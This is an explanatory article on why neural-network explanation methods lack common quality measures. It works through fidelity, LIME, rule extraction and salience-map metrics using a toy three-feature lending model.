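# Why neural network explanations have no common measure of quality, and how research could combine kinds of explanation

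## The main kinds of explanation and the 2018 call for common measures

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of methods that make the behaviour of machine learning systems understandable to people. Much of the work concerns neural networks, which use millions or billions of learned numbers to turn inputs into outputs. Researchers have developed several families of methods for explaining these networks. One method produces a simpler model, another a set of rules, and another a map of the inputs that mattered most, while some networks give a written reason with their answer. Each family has its own usual tests, so scores for a set of rules and scores for a map are on different scales. Researchers surveying the field have complained about this for most of a decade.

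### What a network computes, and why people want it explained

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its input is also a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the answers on a loan form, which pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by some of the parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear step (such as replacing negative sums with zero) and sends the results to the next layer. The final layer gives a score for each possible answer. During training, a program repeatedly runs the network on examples and adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the scores closer to the right answers. Programmers never write down the rule that the finished network uses to distinguish a cat from a dog.

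*Explaining Explanations*, a 2018 survey by Gilpin, Bau and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the example of ResNet, a popular image classifier. ResNet has about 50 million learned parameters and carries out about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify a single picture. Anyone who holds the network can print out every parameter and operation. Gilpin and colleagues accept that this would be a perfectly complete explanation, but it would be of no use to a loan officer.

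Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that a system does not need explanations if its errors have no serious consequences or if people have come to trust it through long study and real use. Their examples of systems that can do without explanations include postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. They say explanations are needed when people have specified the problem incompletely. For example, a bank may want a fair lending model but be unable to define fairness in a form that a computer can optimise, and engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail. An explanation can help a person notice what the specification left out.

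For example, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a support vector machine (an older type of classifier, not a neural network) to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of posts outside its training data. An explanation of one of its predictions showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal the problem because the test posts had the same pattern.

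### A lending model small enough to write out

Nobody can check an explanation of ResNet by hand, so a toy case is useful. Suppose a bank's model takes three yes/no features of an applicant, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. Feature a is a regular salary, b is a guarantor who has signed for the loan, and c is an existing account at the bank. The model computes a score

s = 0.6·(a or b) + 0.4·c

where (a or b) equals 1 if at least one of the two is 1, and it approves the loan when s is at least 0.5. There are only eight possible applicants.

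| a (salary) | b (guarantor) | c (account) | a or b | s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | decline |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | decline |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | approve |

The model approves everyone with a salary or a guarantor and declines everyone else. Once an applicant has one of these, the other adds nothing to the score. An account at the bank always adds 0.4 to the score but never changes a decision. A network with one internal unit and an output unit can compute the score. The internal unit outputs 1 when a + b is at least 1, and the output unit adds 0.6 times that value to 0.4 times c.

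### Five kinds of explanation

A kind of explanation, as the term is used here, is a family of methods whose outputs have the same form. A proxy model is a simpler model that imitates the network, either everywhere or near one input. To produce one, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the outputs and fits the simpler model to them. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, is of the local sort. To explain one prediction it switches off random parts of the input (words in a text, patches of similar pixels in an image), runs the original model on each altered version, and fits a linear model g to the answers by making this sum as small as it can:

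Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the original model, z is an altered input, z′ is the list of parts still present in it, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z gets further from the original input. The user also caps the number of words or patches in g, since a linear model with thousands of terms would explain little. Fitting a linear proxy to all eight of the lending model's scores with equal weights gives 0.15 + 0.3a + 0.3b + 0.4c.

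Rule extraction turns a trained network's behaviour into if-then rules or a decision tree, which is a branching series of questions that ends in a classification. Some methods examine the network neuron by neuron, while others use only its answers. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented an algorithm of the second type, TREPAN, in the 1990s. TREPAN builds a tree from examples that the network has classified. It generates some of these examples itself to fit the branch it is extending, so that deeper branches have enough data. It always extends the branch with the most potential to improve the tree's agreement with the network. The tree's questions can take the form "do at least m of these n conditions hold?", which suits the lending model because it approves if at least one of a and b holds and otherwise declines. Such a tree can run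 in the network's place, so it is also a proxy model, and the two kinds of explanation overlap.

A salience map, which many papers call feature attribution, gives each part of an input a score for how much it mattered to the output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) calculates how sharply the score for a class changes with each pixel, which takes a single backward pass through the network. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) covers different portions of the image with a grey square and records how the output changes. The covering method is easy to apply to the lending model, where an applicant with a salary, no guarantor and an account scores 1.0. Removing the salary lowers the score by 0.6 and removing the account lowers it by 0.4. There is no guarantor to remove, so the map gives 0.6 to the salary, 0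 to the guarantor and 0.4 to the account. The map applies only to that applicant and contains no prediction for anyone else.

Self-explaining networks are built or trained to give an explanation along with the answer. Gilpin and colleagues describe several designs. In an attention network, learned weights control how much of each input reaches later parts of the calculation, and a person can read those weights as a rough map. Other networks train under a constraint that pushes each internal dimension to represent one meaningful factor, such as size or colour. A third design learns from large collections of human-written explanations to produce a "because" sentence. A lending network of this type might output "approved because the applicant has a regular salary". One system in the survey generates its sentence only after it has fixed its decision, which is partly why such networks are hard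 to judge.

A representation explanation is an account of what a layer, a single unit or a direction (a weighted combination of units) inside the network stands for. Researchers produce one by comparing activity inside the network with a concept, meaning a property people can name. In the lending network, the internal unit that responds to a salary or a guarantor might be labelled "has some assured means of repayment". In the method of *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), an analyst specifies the concept after training with a set of example inputs, such as pictures of striped things. More recent work on language models uses sparse autoencoders. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder as a small extra network that learns to rewrite the activity of one layer as a combination of a much larger set of features, only a few of which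 are active at once. Researchers then interpret a feature by finding the inputs that activate it most strongly, or by altering the activity along its direction and observing the effect. Other researchers attach a text description to a single neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) notes that the community has not agreed on how to score these descriptions, and that papers often choose a score without theoretical justification.

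Other lists divide the field differently. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, includes a family of explanations by example. One type is the counterfactual, the smallest change to an input that would alter the outcome. For the applicant above, that change would be losing the salary. The review also places LIME in two families, because LIME fits a local proxy and then presents the proxy's weights as attributions.

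### The taxonomy of Gilpin and colleagues

Gilpin and colleagues sorted this material by what an explanation is about. An explanation of *processing* shows why a particular input led to a particular output, and they compare it to a trace of a running program. An explanation of *representation* describes what information the network contains, and they compare it to a description of the program's data structures. The third category, *explanation-producing* systems, consists of networks designed to be easier to explain. They also suggest evaluations for each category.

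| Category | Methods in it | Suggested evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Processing | proxy models, decision trees, rule extraction, salience maps | completeness compared with the original model; completeness on a substitute task |
| Representation | roles of layers, neurons and vectors (directions) | completeness on a substitute task; detecting biased models |
| Explanation-producing | attention, disentangled representations, generated explanations | human evaluation; detecting biased models |

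Gilpin and colleagues hold that people can judge an explanation by its interpretability and its completeness. An explanation is interpretable if it describes the system simply enough, and in familiar enough words, for its audience to understand. It is complete if it describes the system accurately, and it becomes more complete as it lets someone anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. The two are hard to achieve together. A full printout of ResNet is complete but almost impossible to interpret, while a one-line summary is easy to understand but leaves out nearly everything. They therefore recommend judging a method across its whole range of explanations, from the simplest to the most detailed, rather than at a single point. They also consider it unethical to win trust with a simplified description whose limits the user cannot understand. If researchers relied only on people's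 ratings, they could end up building persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

The four types of evaluation in the table come from the reviewed literature. Completeness compared with the original model applies most directly to a proxy, because researchers can run both and compare their outputs. Many explanations do not output a decision, so researchers use a substitute task to check some other attribute. For a salience map, they could cover each part of the image in turn, record the effect on the network's output, and measure how well the map correlates with those effects. To test whether an explanation can detect a biased model, researchers train some networks to depend on a known pattern and others to ignore it, then check whether the explanation distinguishes the two groups. In human evaluation, people rate how reasonable an explanation is, or use it to predict the network's behaviour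 or spot its biases.

No evaluation in the table appears in all three rows, and the processing and explanation-producing rows have none in common. Even when two rows share an evaluation, the results may not be comparable. The substitute task for a salience map is matching the record of covered patches, and the result is a correlation. For a layer, the task is solving a new problem with that layer's output, such as telling bird species apart, and the result is an accuracy. There is no obvious way to convert one into the other. The table is a set of suggestions, and Gilpin and colleagues add that explanations of all three categories can be tested for completeness on some critical characteristic of the model. However, they do not propose a characteristic that would serve for all three.

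The 2018 survey found the research "siloed". Papers tended to improve one category of technique and paid less attention to combining categories into a more effective explanation. The representation column also had fewer entries than the other two, largely because such work is hard to evaluate. User studies do not always suit it, and experiments that add or remove representations are hard to run. Sparse autoencoders and neuron descriptions have since added a good deal to that column. The survey recommended research and evaluation across the categories, and called for standardised metrics. It also encouraged diverse metrics, each suited to the purpose of the explanation. These recommendations are in some tension, and the survey leaves open how far metrics can be standardised when explanations serve different purposes.

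The call is for research that crosses categories of explanation. Such research could join a rule about the lending network's decisions to an account of what its internal unit represents, or check the sentence that a self-explaining network produces against either the rule or the account. A study that compared LIME, TREPAN and a gradient map on one network would be useful but would not cross categories, because proxy models, extracted rules and salience maps all belong to the processing category.

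### Tests with users, tests with stand-ins, and tests without people

A year earlier, Doshi-Velez and Kim had sorted evaluations by who takes part in them. Their most demanding level is *application-grounded* evaluation, in which real users perform the real task or a part of it. If an explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, the researcher should test whether doctors make fewer errors when they use it. An important baseline is how much an explanation written by another person would help. In *human-grounded* evaluation, people, often without special training, do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change for the output to change. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people and uses a formal quantity as a proxy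 for quality, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of features in a linear model.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally-grounded tests, the cheapest level, most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the stand-in tracks something people need. They also allow these tests for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical. They saw that stand-ins are hard to compare across kinds of explanation, and asked how anyone would compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes (typical examples). They suggested a large grid with real tasks as rows and methods as columns, where each cell records how well people perform that task with that method. Statistical analysis of the grid might then reveal which qualities of an explanation matter for which tasks. They admitted that the grid would be expensive, since every cell requires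 an evaluation in a real application.

Few papers on explainable AI report testing their explanations with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database of scientific literature and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 used terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and when the team read those, they found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers, included one. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it would miss user studies mentioned only in the body of a paper, and the true share is probably higher. Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold error would leave it at 7%. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part.

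Researchers still use the three levels. In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) want anyone who proposes a new way of scoring explanations to state which level it belongs to, partly to stop researchers from drawing conclusions about people from purely technical scores. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) traces current taxonomies of evaluation back to Doshi-Velez and Kim, and still lists the lack of standardised procedures among the field's difficulties.

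### Properties, metrics and benchmarks

Part of the confusion is over terms. A property is a quality that an explanation ought to have. Faithfulness, for instance, is how accurately an explanation describes the network, and plausibility is how well it matches what people expect, whether or not it is faithful. A metric is a procedure that turns a property into a number. Fidelity, in the narrow sense, measures how often, or how closely, a proxy model or rule set reproduces the network's outputs, so it captures one aspect of faithfulness for explanations that have outputs to compare. Gipiškis and Kurasova stress that several metrics can target the same property and lead to different conclusions. They also report, drawing on eleven earlier surveys, that papers use one name for different calculations and different names for one property. They leave unsettled whether "faithfulness" in one paper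 corresponds to "fidelity" in another. The properties are also distinct from one another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of salience methods, treats faithfulness, stability and usefulness to people as separate quantities and does not assume that any of them covers the rest.

Raji and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), define a benchmark as a combination of datasets and a metric. The combination represents some task or ability, and a community of researchers adopts it as a shared framework for comparing methods. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) broadens the definition to include tests that involve people. A benchmark for explanations must also specify the networks to be explained, because explanations of different networks answer different questions.

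In the lending example, faithfulness is the property, and one metric for it is the share of the eight applicants on whom a rule set and the model agree. That metric, the model, the list of applicants and a limit on how many of them a method may query together make a tiny benchmark. It could test any method that extracts rules, as well as a proxy model with a cut-off for approval, but not the salience map of 0.6, 0, 0.4, which contains no decision to compare with the model's. Researchers have tended to respond to such gaps by inventing more metrics. In 2025, Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups, which covered the different kinds of explanation very unevenly.

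## How closely a proxy model or a set of rules copies the network

Fidelity, the agreement between a network and a proxy model or set of rules that copies it, is one of the most common scores for these explanations. It is simple to calculate, but the result depends on which inputs the researcher tests, which of the network's outputs the copy has to match, and how large the copy may be.

### Copying decisions and copying scores

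When a network sorts inputs into classes, fidelity is the share of tested inputs on which the copy gives the same class as the network:

fidelity = (inputs given the same class by both) ÷ (inputs tested)

When the network gives a score, exact matches are rare, and researchers measure the size of the gap instead. They either average the squared error (f(x) − g(x))² over the tested inputs, where f is the network and g the copy, or report R²:

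R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − g(x))² ÷ Σ(f(x) − m)²

Here m is the network's average score. A perfect copy has an R² of 1. A copy that always outputs m has an R² of 0, and a copy less accurate than that has a negative R².

The lending model shows how far the two measures can diverge. The straight line that best fits its eight scores is 0.15 + 0.3a + 0.3b + 0.4c, where a, b and c stand for a salary, a guarantor and an account at the bank.

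| a, b, c | Model's score | Line's score | Model's decision | Line's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.0 | 0.15 | decline | decline |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.4 | 0.55 | decline | approve |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.6 | 0.45 | approve | decline |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0.85 | approve | approve |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.45 | approve | decline |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1.0 | 0.85 | approve | approve |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.6 | 0.75 | approve | approve |
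| 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.15 | approve | approve |

The line misses every score by exactly 0.15, so the squared errors add up to 0.18. The squared distances of the model's scores from their average of 0.65 add up to 0.86, so R² is 1 − 0.18/0.86, or about 0.79. Despite this fairly high R², the line matches only five of the eight decisions at the bank's cut-off of 0.5, while a copy that approved everyone would match six. The line approves the applicant who has only an account, and declines the one who has only a salary and the one who has only a guarantor.

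The rule "approve if a or b" matches all eight decisions, but it leaves out the account, which changes the score by 0.4. The rule doesn't produce scores, but a researcher could give each applicant it approves that group's average score, 0.8, and each of the others their group's average, 0.2. The rule's R² would then be about 0.63, which is lower than the line's.

Fidelity is also different from accuracy, which measures how often a model's answers are correct. Suppose that every applicant would repay except the one with none of the three features. The lending model is then wrong about one applicant, the one with only an account. The rule "approve if a or b" repeats that mistake, so its fidelity is 8/8 and its accuracy 7/8. The rule "approve if a or b or c" corrects the mistake, so its fidelity is 7/8 and its accuracy 8/8. A bank looking for a better lending policy should prefer the longer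 rule, but an auditor who wants to know what the existing model does should not, because that rule hides the error. With only two classes, a copy can match either the network or the truth on any input that the network gets wrong, but not both.

Some descriptions blur this distinction. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) describes the fidelity used in older work on rules as the difference in accuracy between the explanation and the network. That difference can be zero even when the two disagree. The rule "approve if b or c" is wrong only about the applicant who has just a salary, so it is exactly as accurate as the lending model, but the two disagree on two of the eight applicants.

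### How LIME fits a line near one input

LIME is a local approximation method that fits a linear model to the original model's scores on altered versions of one input. It makes each version by keeping a random number of randomly chosen parts, and in an image it turns the removed patches grey. In one timing test with 5,000 altered inputs, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. For the Inception image classifier, each explanation took around ten minutes.

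LIME calculates the weight of each altered input z from its distance to the original x:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² ÷ σ²)

D is that distance, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. With a small σ, only inputs close to x have much influence. LIME adds a complexity penalty Ω(g) to the weighted squared error to trade error against length. In the published version, the penalty is zero up to K features and infinite beyond that, which caps the length. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME selects K features with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and then fits the weights of the selected features by least squares.

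For the applicant with a salary and an account but no guarantor, only two parts are present, so the application has four possible versions, with scores of 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. The line 0.6a + 0.4c fits all four perfectly. If the user allows only one feature, the best choice under equal weights is the salary, with the line 0.2 + 0.6a, and R² falls to 0.69.

The applicant who has all three features is a harder case, because LIME's coefficients depend on the width of the neighbourhood. With equal weights on all eight versions, the salary and the guarantor each get 0.3, as in the table. If the weight halves with every feature removed, those two coefficients fall to 0.2. They approach zero as the neighbourhood shrinks further, because removing either feature alone does not change the score. The account keeps its 0.4 throughout. A very local line therefore fits the nearby scores almost perfectly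 but gives nearly all its weight to the account, the one feature that never affects a decision. The user cannot tell from the fit which width is right.

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished this local fidelity from global fidelity, and warned that features that matter near one input may not matter overall. They pointed out that no line will be faithful if the model curves sharply even close to x. Some behaviour also doesn't depend on parts, they noted, so no list of patches can explain why a model labels sepia photographs as "retro". They suggested calculating how well the line fits the altered inputs and showing the user the result.

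### How DeepRED turns layers into rules

Methods that extract rules usually aim to describe the whole network. DeepRED, which Gilpin and colleagues reviewed in 2018, does this by working backwards through the layers. It extends CRED, an older algorithm that could handle only shallow networks.

DeepRED first removes inputs that the network hardly needs. It then runs examples through the network and records the activity of the internal units. It uses C4.5, a standard tree-building algorithm, to fit a decision tree that predicts the network's output class from the activity of the last internal layer. The tree consists of threshold tests, such as whether a certain unit is above 0.5. DeepRED treats each test as a new yes/no target and fits another tree to predict its result from the layer before. It repeats this until the tests apply to the inputs. Finally, it substitutes the resulting rules into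 one another so that they refer only to inputs, and deletes rules that are redundant or can never apply.

In the lending network, the output unit receives the account and the activity h of the one internal unit. DeepRED copies the network's decisions and not its scores. Because the account never changes the decision, the tree that predicts the decision needs only one question, "is h above 0.5?" A second tree predicts the answer to that question from the inputs. It predicts yes if a is 1, and otherwise yes only if b is 1. Substituting the second tree into the first gives the rule "approve if a or b".

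The substitution step can produce enormous rule sets on larger networks. Gilpin and colleagues write that DeepRED's trees closely match the network but are often quite large, and that the time and memory it needs limit which networks it can handle. Craven and Shavlik reported high fidelity for TREPAN, which does not examine the network's internal units.

Researchers who extract rules from networks had an agreed list of criteria early on. In a 1995 survey, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle compared rule-extraction methods on five dimensions: the expressive power of the rules (whether they can state "at least two of these five", for instance), how far the method looks inside the network (which they called translucency), whether it needs a specially trained network, how much computation it takes, and the quality of the rules. They divided quality into accuracy on new cases, fidelity to the network,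 consistency between rule sets from repeated training runs, and comprehensibility, which they measured by the number of rules and of conditions in each. The list suits rules well but transfers poorly to other kinds of explanation, such as salience maps, which have no conditions to count.

### The choice of inputs and the size of the copy

A fidelity score applies only to the inputs it was measured on. The line in the table matches three out of four decisions for applicants with an account, but two out of four for those without one. If a bank's records include nobody who has a guarantor but no salary, the rule "approve if a" matches every record but fails on the first such applicant. Methods that generate their own inputs can fill such gaps, but they also test the copy on combinations that may never occur.

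Larger experiments also show the effect of the data. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) ran LIME and two salience methods on models for 32 datasets. They scored the feature weights partly by altering features and observing how the model's predictions changed, which tests faithfulness but not how well LIME's line fits. More accurate models did not always have better explanations. The complexity of the dataset and the distribution of its features seemed to matter more. A good result on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good, even when the models are equally accurate.

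The number of decisions the line matches also depends on its cut-off. If the bank lowers the line's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 and leaves the model's unchanged, the line matches seven decisions instead of five, though its coefficients and R² stay the same.

Size has the largest effect, because a copy of unlimited length can list the network's answer for every input. Gilpin and colleagues noted that proxy models are attractive to benchmark because researchers can measure both a proxy's complexity and its faithfulness, and plot one against the other. For the lending model, the whole plot fits in a small table. The middle column gives the most decisions that any rule using a given number of features can match, and the last column gives the best R² for a linear model with that many.

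| Features allowed | Decisions matched by the best rule | R² of the best line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 of 8 (approve everyone) | 0 |
| 1 | 6 of 8 | 0.37 (account) |
| 2 | 8 of 8 (salary, guarantor) | 0.58 (account and either of the others) |
| 3 | 8 of 8 | 0.79 |

Rules would look useless for this model in a comparison that used one feature, and perfect in one that used two. The account is the best single feature for copying scores but does not help at all in copying decisions. A reader who saw only one row of the table could not tell whether a method was good or its inventor had picked a convenient size.

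One weakness of curves is that they depend on how well the method searches. No single feature improves on approving everyone, so a method that adds one feature at a time and stops when agreement stops rising would never find the rule. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) reports the same failure in an experiment designed to produce it. The task had 16 features, and the explanation was a set of features of limited size. A greedy method chose a distracting feature first and then stopped, because no other single feature reduced the error. In 28 of the 30 runs that allowed three or more features, it finished with an error of one quarter. In all 40 runs, the paper's proposed method found a set with no error. A flat curve can therefore mean that the search got stuck, even when a short, accurate explanation exists.

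One condition in a rule and one weight in a linear model both count as one feature in the table, but people may not find them equally easy to use. Comparing two rule-extraction methods on such a curve is reasonable, but putting trees and linear models on the same curve requires deciding how many weights are as hard to read as one branch, which fidelity doesn't measure.

### Guidotti's test against known rules

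Even a copy of sensible size with perfect fidelity can give the wrong reason. For example, the rule "if the applicant has a salary and an account, approve" is never wrong, because the lending model approves both applicants who meet its conditions. But a customer who read the rule would wrongly conclude that the account helped.

Guidotti (2021), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, objected to fidelity in general because it checks only whether an explanation leads to the same decision as the model. The explanation's content can be wrong even when the decisions match. Guidotti therefore built artificial classifiers whose reasons are known in advance, applied explanation methods to them as black boxes, and compared each explanation with the true reason. For a classifier made of rules, the true reason is the rule that applies to the input. For a classifier made from a formula,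 the procedure finds the closest point at which the decision would change and takes the formula's slope along each feature there as that feature's true importance.

According to the summary in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, methods that produce rules failed to recover all the features in the true conditions as the number of features grew. Methods that score feature importance overlooked some relevant features and gave others the wrong weight.

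Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Explanations Go Linear* with newer methods, including their own, ILLUME. ILLUME trains one simple model to imitate the black box on all inputs. It first applies a linear transformation specific to each input, so that the simple model can adapt to local behaviour. With a decision tree as the simple model, ILLUME produces rules. The team built five rule-based and five linear classifiers for each of five feature counts, from 4 to 64, and explained 2,048 inputs per classifier. At most 16 features carried information, and the rest were noise.

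They scored a rule by comparing its numerical limits with those of the true rule. A limit that is off by d scores 1/(1 + d²), and a missing limit scores 0. The rule's score is the average of these values, so a perfect score is 1. They scored importances by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights are in the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Features (informative) | ILLUME's rules: correctness | ILLUME's tree: predictive accuracy | LIME's importances: correctness |
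|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (4) | 0.531 | 72% | 0.420 |
| 8 (8) | 0.339 | 74% | 0.267 |
| 16 (16) | 0.240 | 73% | 0.102 |
| 32 (16) | 0.200 | 72% | 0.076 |
| 64 (16) | 0.166 | 70% | 0.054 |

The tree's ability to predict decisions hardly changes down the table, while the correctness of its rules falls by more than two-thirds. Some of this fall is expected, since a classifier with 16 informative features has more conditions to recover than one with four. But the scores keep dropping in the last two rows, where only noise is added. Mismatched decisions cannot be the cause, because whenever ILLUME's tree and the classifier disagree, ILLUME uses the explanation of a similar input on which they agree. Every rule in the test therefore came from an input on which the two agreed, and most of its content was still wrong at the larger sizes. The columns for rules and for LIME come from different classifiers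 and different formulas, so a reader can compare scores within each column but cannot compare 0.531 with 0.420.

A plain decision tree trained on the original features got the best scores for rules. Piaggesi and colleagues expected this, because the known rules came from decision trees trained on the same features. A test with known rules therefore favours explanations that have the same form as those rules.

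*Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) describes a stricter version of the test, in which each classifier is a single rule about credit applicants and the explanation should match that rule exactly. Explanations can be exact matches, rules that hold but contain superfluous conditions (like the salary-and-account rule above), or rules that do not always hold. Across 1,000 classifiers, one of the five algorithms, GeneticRule, always found the exact rule when it had few conditions. With eight conditions, 11% of GeneticRule's explanations did not always hold. One-rule classifiers are among the easiest to explain, and neural networks are much harder.

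Akhavan Rahnama raises another difficulty, which he calls the blame problem. If researchers train a separate model on data generated by a known formula, the model may not have learned that formula, so when an explanation scores poorly, either the explanation or the model could be at fault. Piaggesi and colleagues avoided this by explaining the known classifiers directly. But those classifiers are simple, and a method that succeeds on them may still fail on a network.

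Real datasets have no answer key, so Piaggesi and colleagues used another measure, which they call "faithfulness or fidelity". It is the rank correlation, across pairs of inputs, between the difference in the model's predictions and the difference in the explanations, so a method scores well if similar predictions receive similar explanations. Over 18 datasets, ILLUME's rules reached 0.658 at their best settings, compared with 0.600 for Anchor and 0.500 for LORE, two established methods that produce a rule for each prediction. These figures are correlations rather than shares of matching decisions, so they cannot be compared with the fidelity that Craven and Shavlik reported for TREPAN, or with the lending rule's eight out of eight.

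## Whether a salience map marks what the network uses

A salience map makes no prediction that researchers could compare with the network's, so most tests change the input instead. If a map marks the parts that the network uses, removing those parts should change the network's score, and removing the others should make little difference. Researchers have turned this idea into many formulas, which often give the best score to different maps of the same network.

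### Gradient maps and occlusion maps

An occlusion map records how far the score falls when a researcher removes each part of the input on its own. In the lending model, removing a feature means setting it to 0. For the applicant who has a salary (a), a guarantor (b) and an account (c), removing the salary or the guarantor alone leaves the score at 1.0, so the map gives each of them 0. Removing the account lowers the score to 0.6, so the map gives it 0.4. The model would decline this applicant if both the salary and the guarantor were removed, but removing one feature at a time cannot reveal that.

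A gradient map records how steeply the score changes when a feature changes by a tiny amount. Slopes require features that vary continuously, so we can replace "a or b" in the model with the smaller of a + b and 1, which gives the same score for all eight applicants. For this applicant, a + b is 2. A slight change in either feature keeps the sum above 1, so both slopes are 0, while the slope for the account is 0.4. The gradient map matches the occlusion map here and also misses the model's use of a and b. Researchers call this problem saturation, where a feature has already had its full effect, so small changes to it leave the score the same.

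Integrated Gradients, a popular refinement, averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one. If the baseline is the applicant who has nothing, a + b reaches 1 halfway along the line. The slope for the salary is 0.6 in the first half and 0 in the second, so the salary gets the average, 0.3. The guarantor also gets 0.3 and the account gets 0.4. The three numbers add up to 1.0, the difference between the two applicants' scores, as the method guarantees. Integrated Gradients can still give 0 to features that affect the output. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the function (x₁ − x₂)² at the point (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline. Both features get 0 because x₁ and x₂ cancel all along the line, which makes both slopes 0 there, although changing either feature alone would change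 the output.

We now have two maps of the lending model for the same applicant, (0, 0, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), and both are arithmetically correct. A test of faithfulness should help someone choose between them.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues introduced two widely used measures in 2020 for explanations that pick out words in a text. Let s(x) be the network's score for the class it chose, and let R be the set of features in the explanation. For a salience map, R can be the highest-scoring features.

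comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

If a salience map marks the features the network uses, removing them should lower the network's score, so comprehensiveness should be high. Sufficiency should be low, because the score should stay close to the original when only those features are kept.

For the applicant with all three features, suppose one explanation includes only the salary, {a}. Removing the salary leaves the score at 1.0, so comprehensiveness is 0. Keeping only the salary gives 0.6, so sufficiency is 0.4. Suppose another explanation includes only the account, {c}. Removing the account lowers the score to 0.6, so comprehensiveness is 0.4. Keeping only the account gives 0.4, so sufficiency is 0.6. Since higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, {c} is better on the first measure and {a} on the second. More data would not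 settle which explanation is better, because the model is fully known and the arithmetic is exact.

Some papers use the names "comprehensiveness" and "sufficiency" for different formulas. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sets comprehensiveness to 1 if removing the named features changes the predicted class, and sufficiency to 1 if keeping only those features preserves it. A high value is therefore good for both, and neither measures how much the score changes.

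| Features named | Comprehensiveness (score) | Sufficiency (score; low is good) | Comprehensiveness (class) | Sufficiency (class; high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| {c} | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| {a, b} | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| {a, c} | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows correspond to rules from the previous section. The rule "approve if a or b", which uses {a, b}, matches all eight decisions. The misleading rule "if the applicant has a salary and an account, approve" uses {a, c}. The misleading pair ranks higher under the original form of sufficiency, because the account raises the score, while the correct pair ranks higher under the class version of comprehensiveness. Anyone who converts rules into sets of features to compare them with maps therefore has to decide first whether the explanation is about decisions or scores.

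Naming all three features would score perfectly on all four measures, so a comparison also needs a limit on length. DeYoung and colleagues averaged results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A curve avoids the choice of a single length. For a deletion curve, the researcher removes features from the most important to the least and records the score after each step. An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred input and restores features in the same order. With d features, and S_k for the k features that the map ranks highest, the areas under the curves are roughly

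deletion = (1/d) Σ s(x without S_k)

insertion = (1/d) Σ s(x with only S_k)

where k runs from 1 to d. A good map should have a low deletion area and a high insertion area. A close relative, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averages the falls in score instead of the scores that remain.

| Order of importance | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Scores during insertion | Insertion area |
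|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, a, b | 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.40 | 0.4, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.80 |
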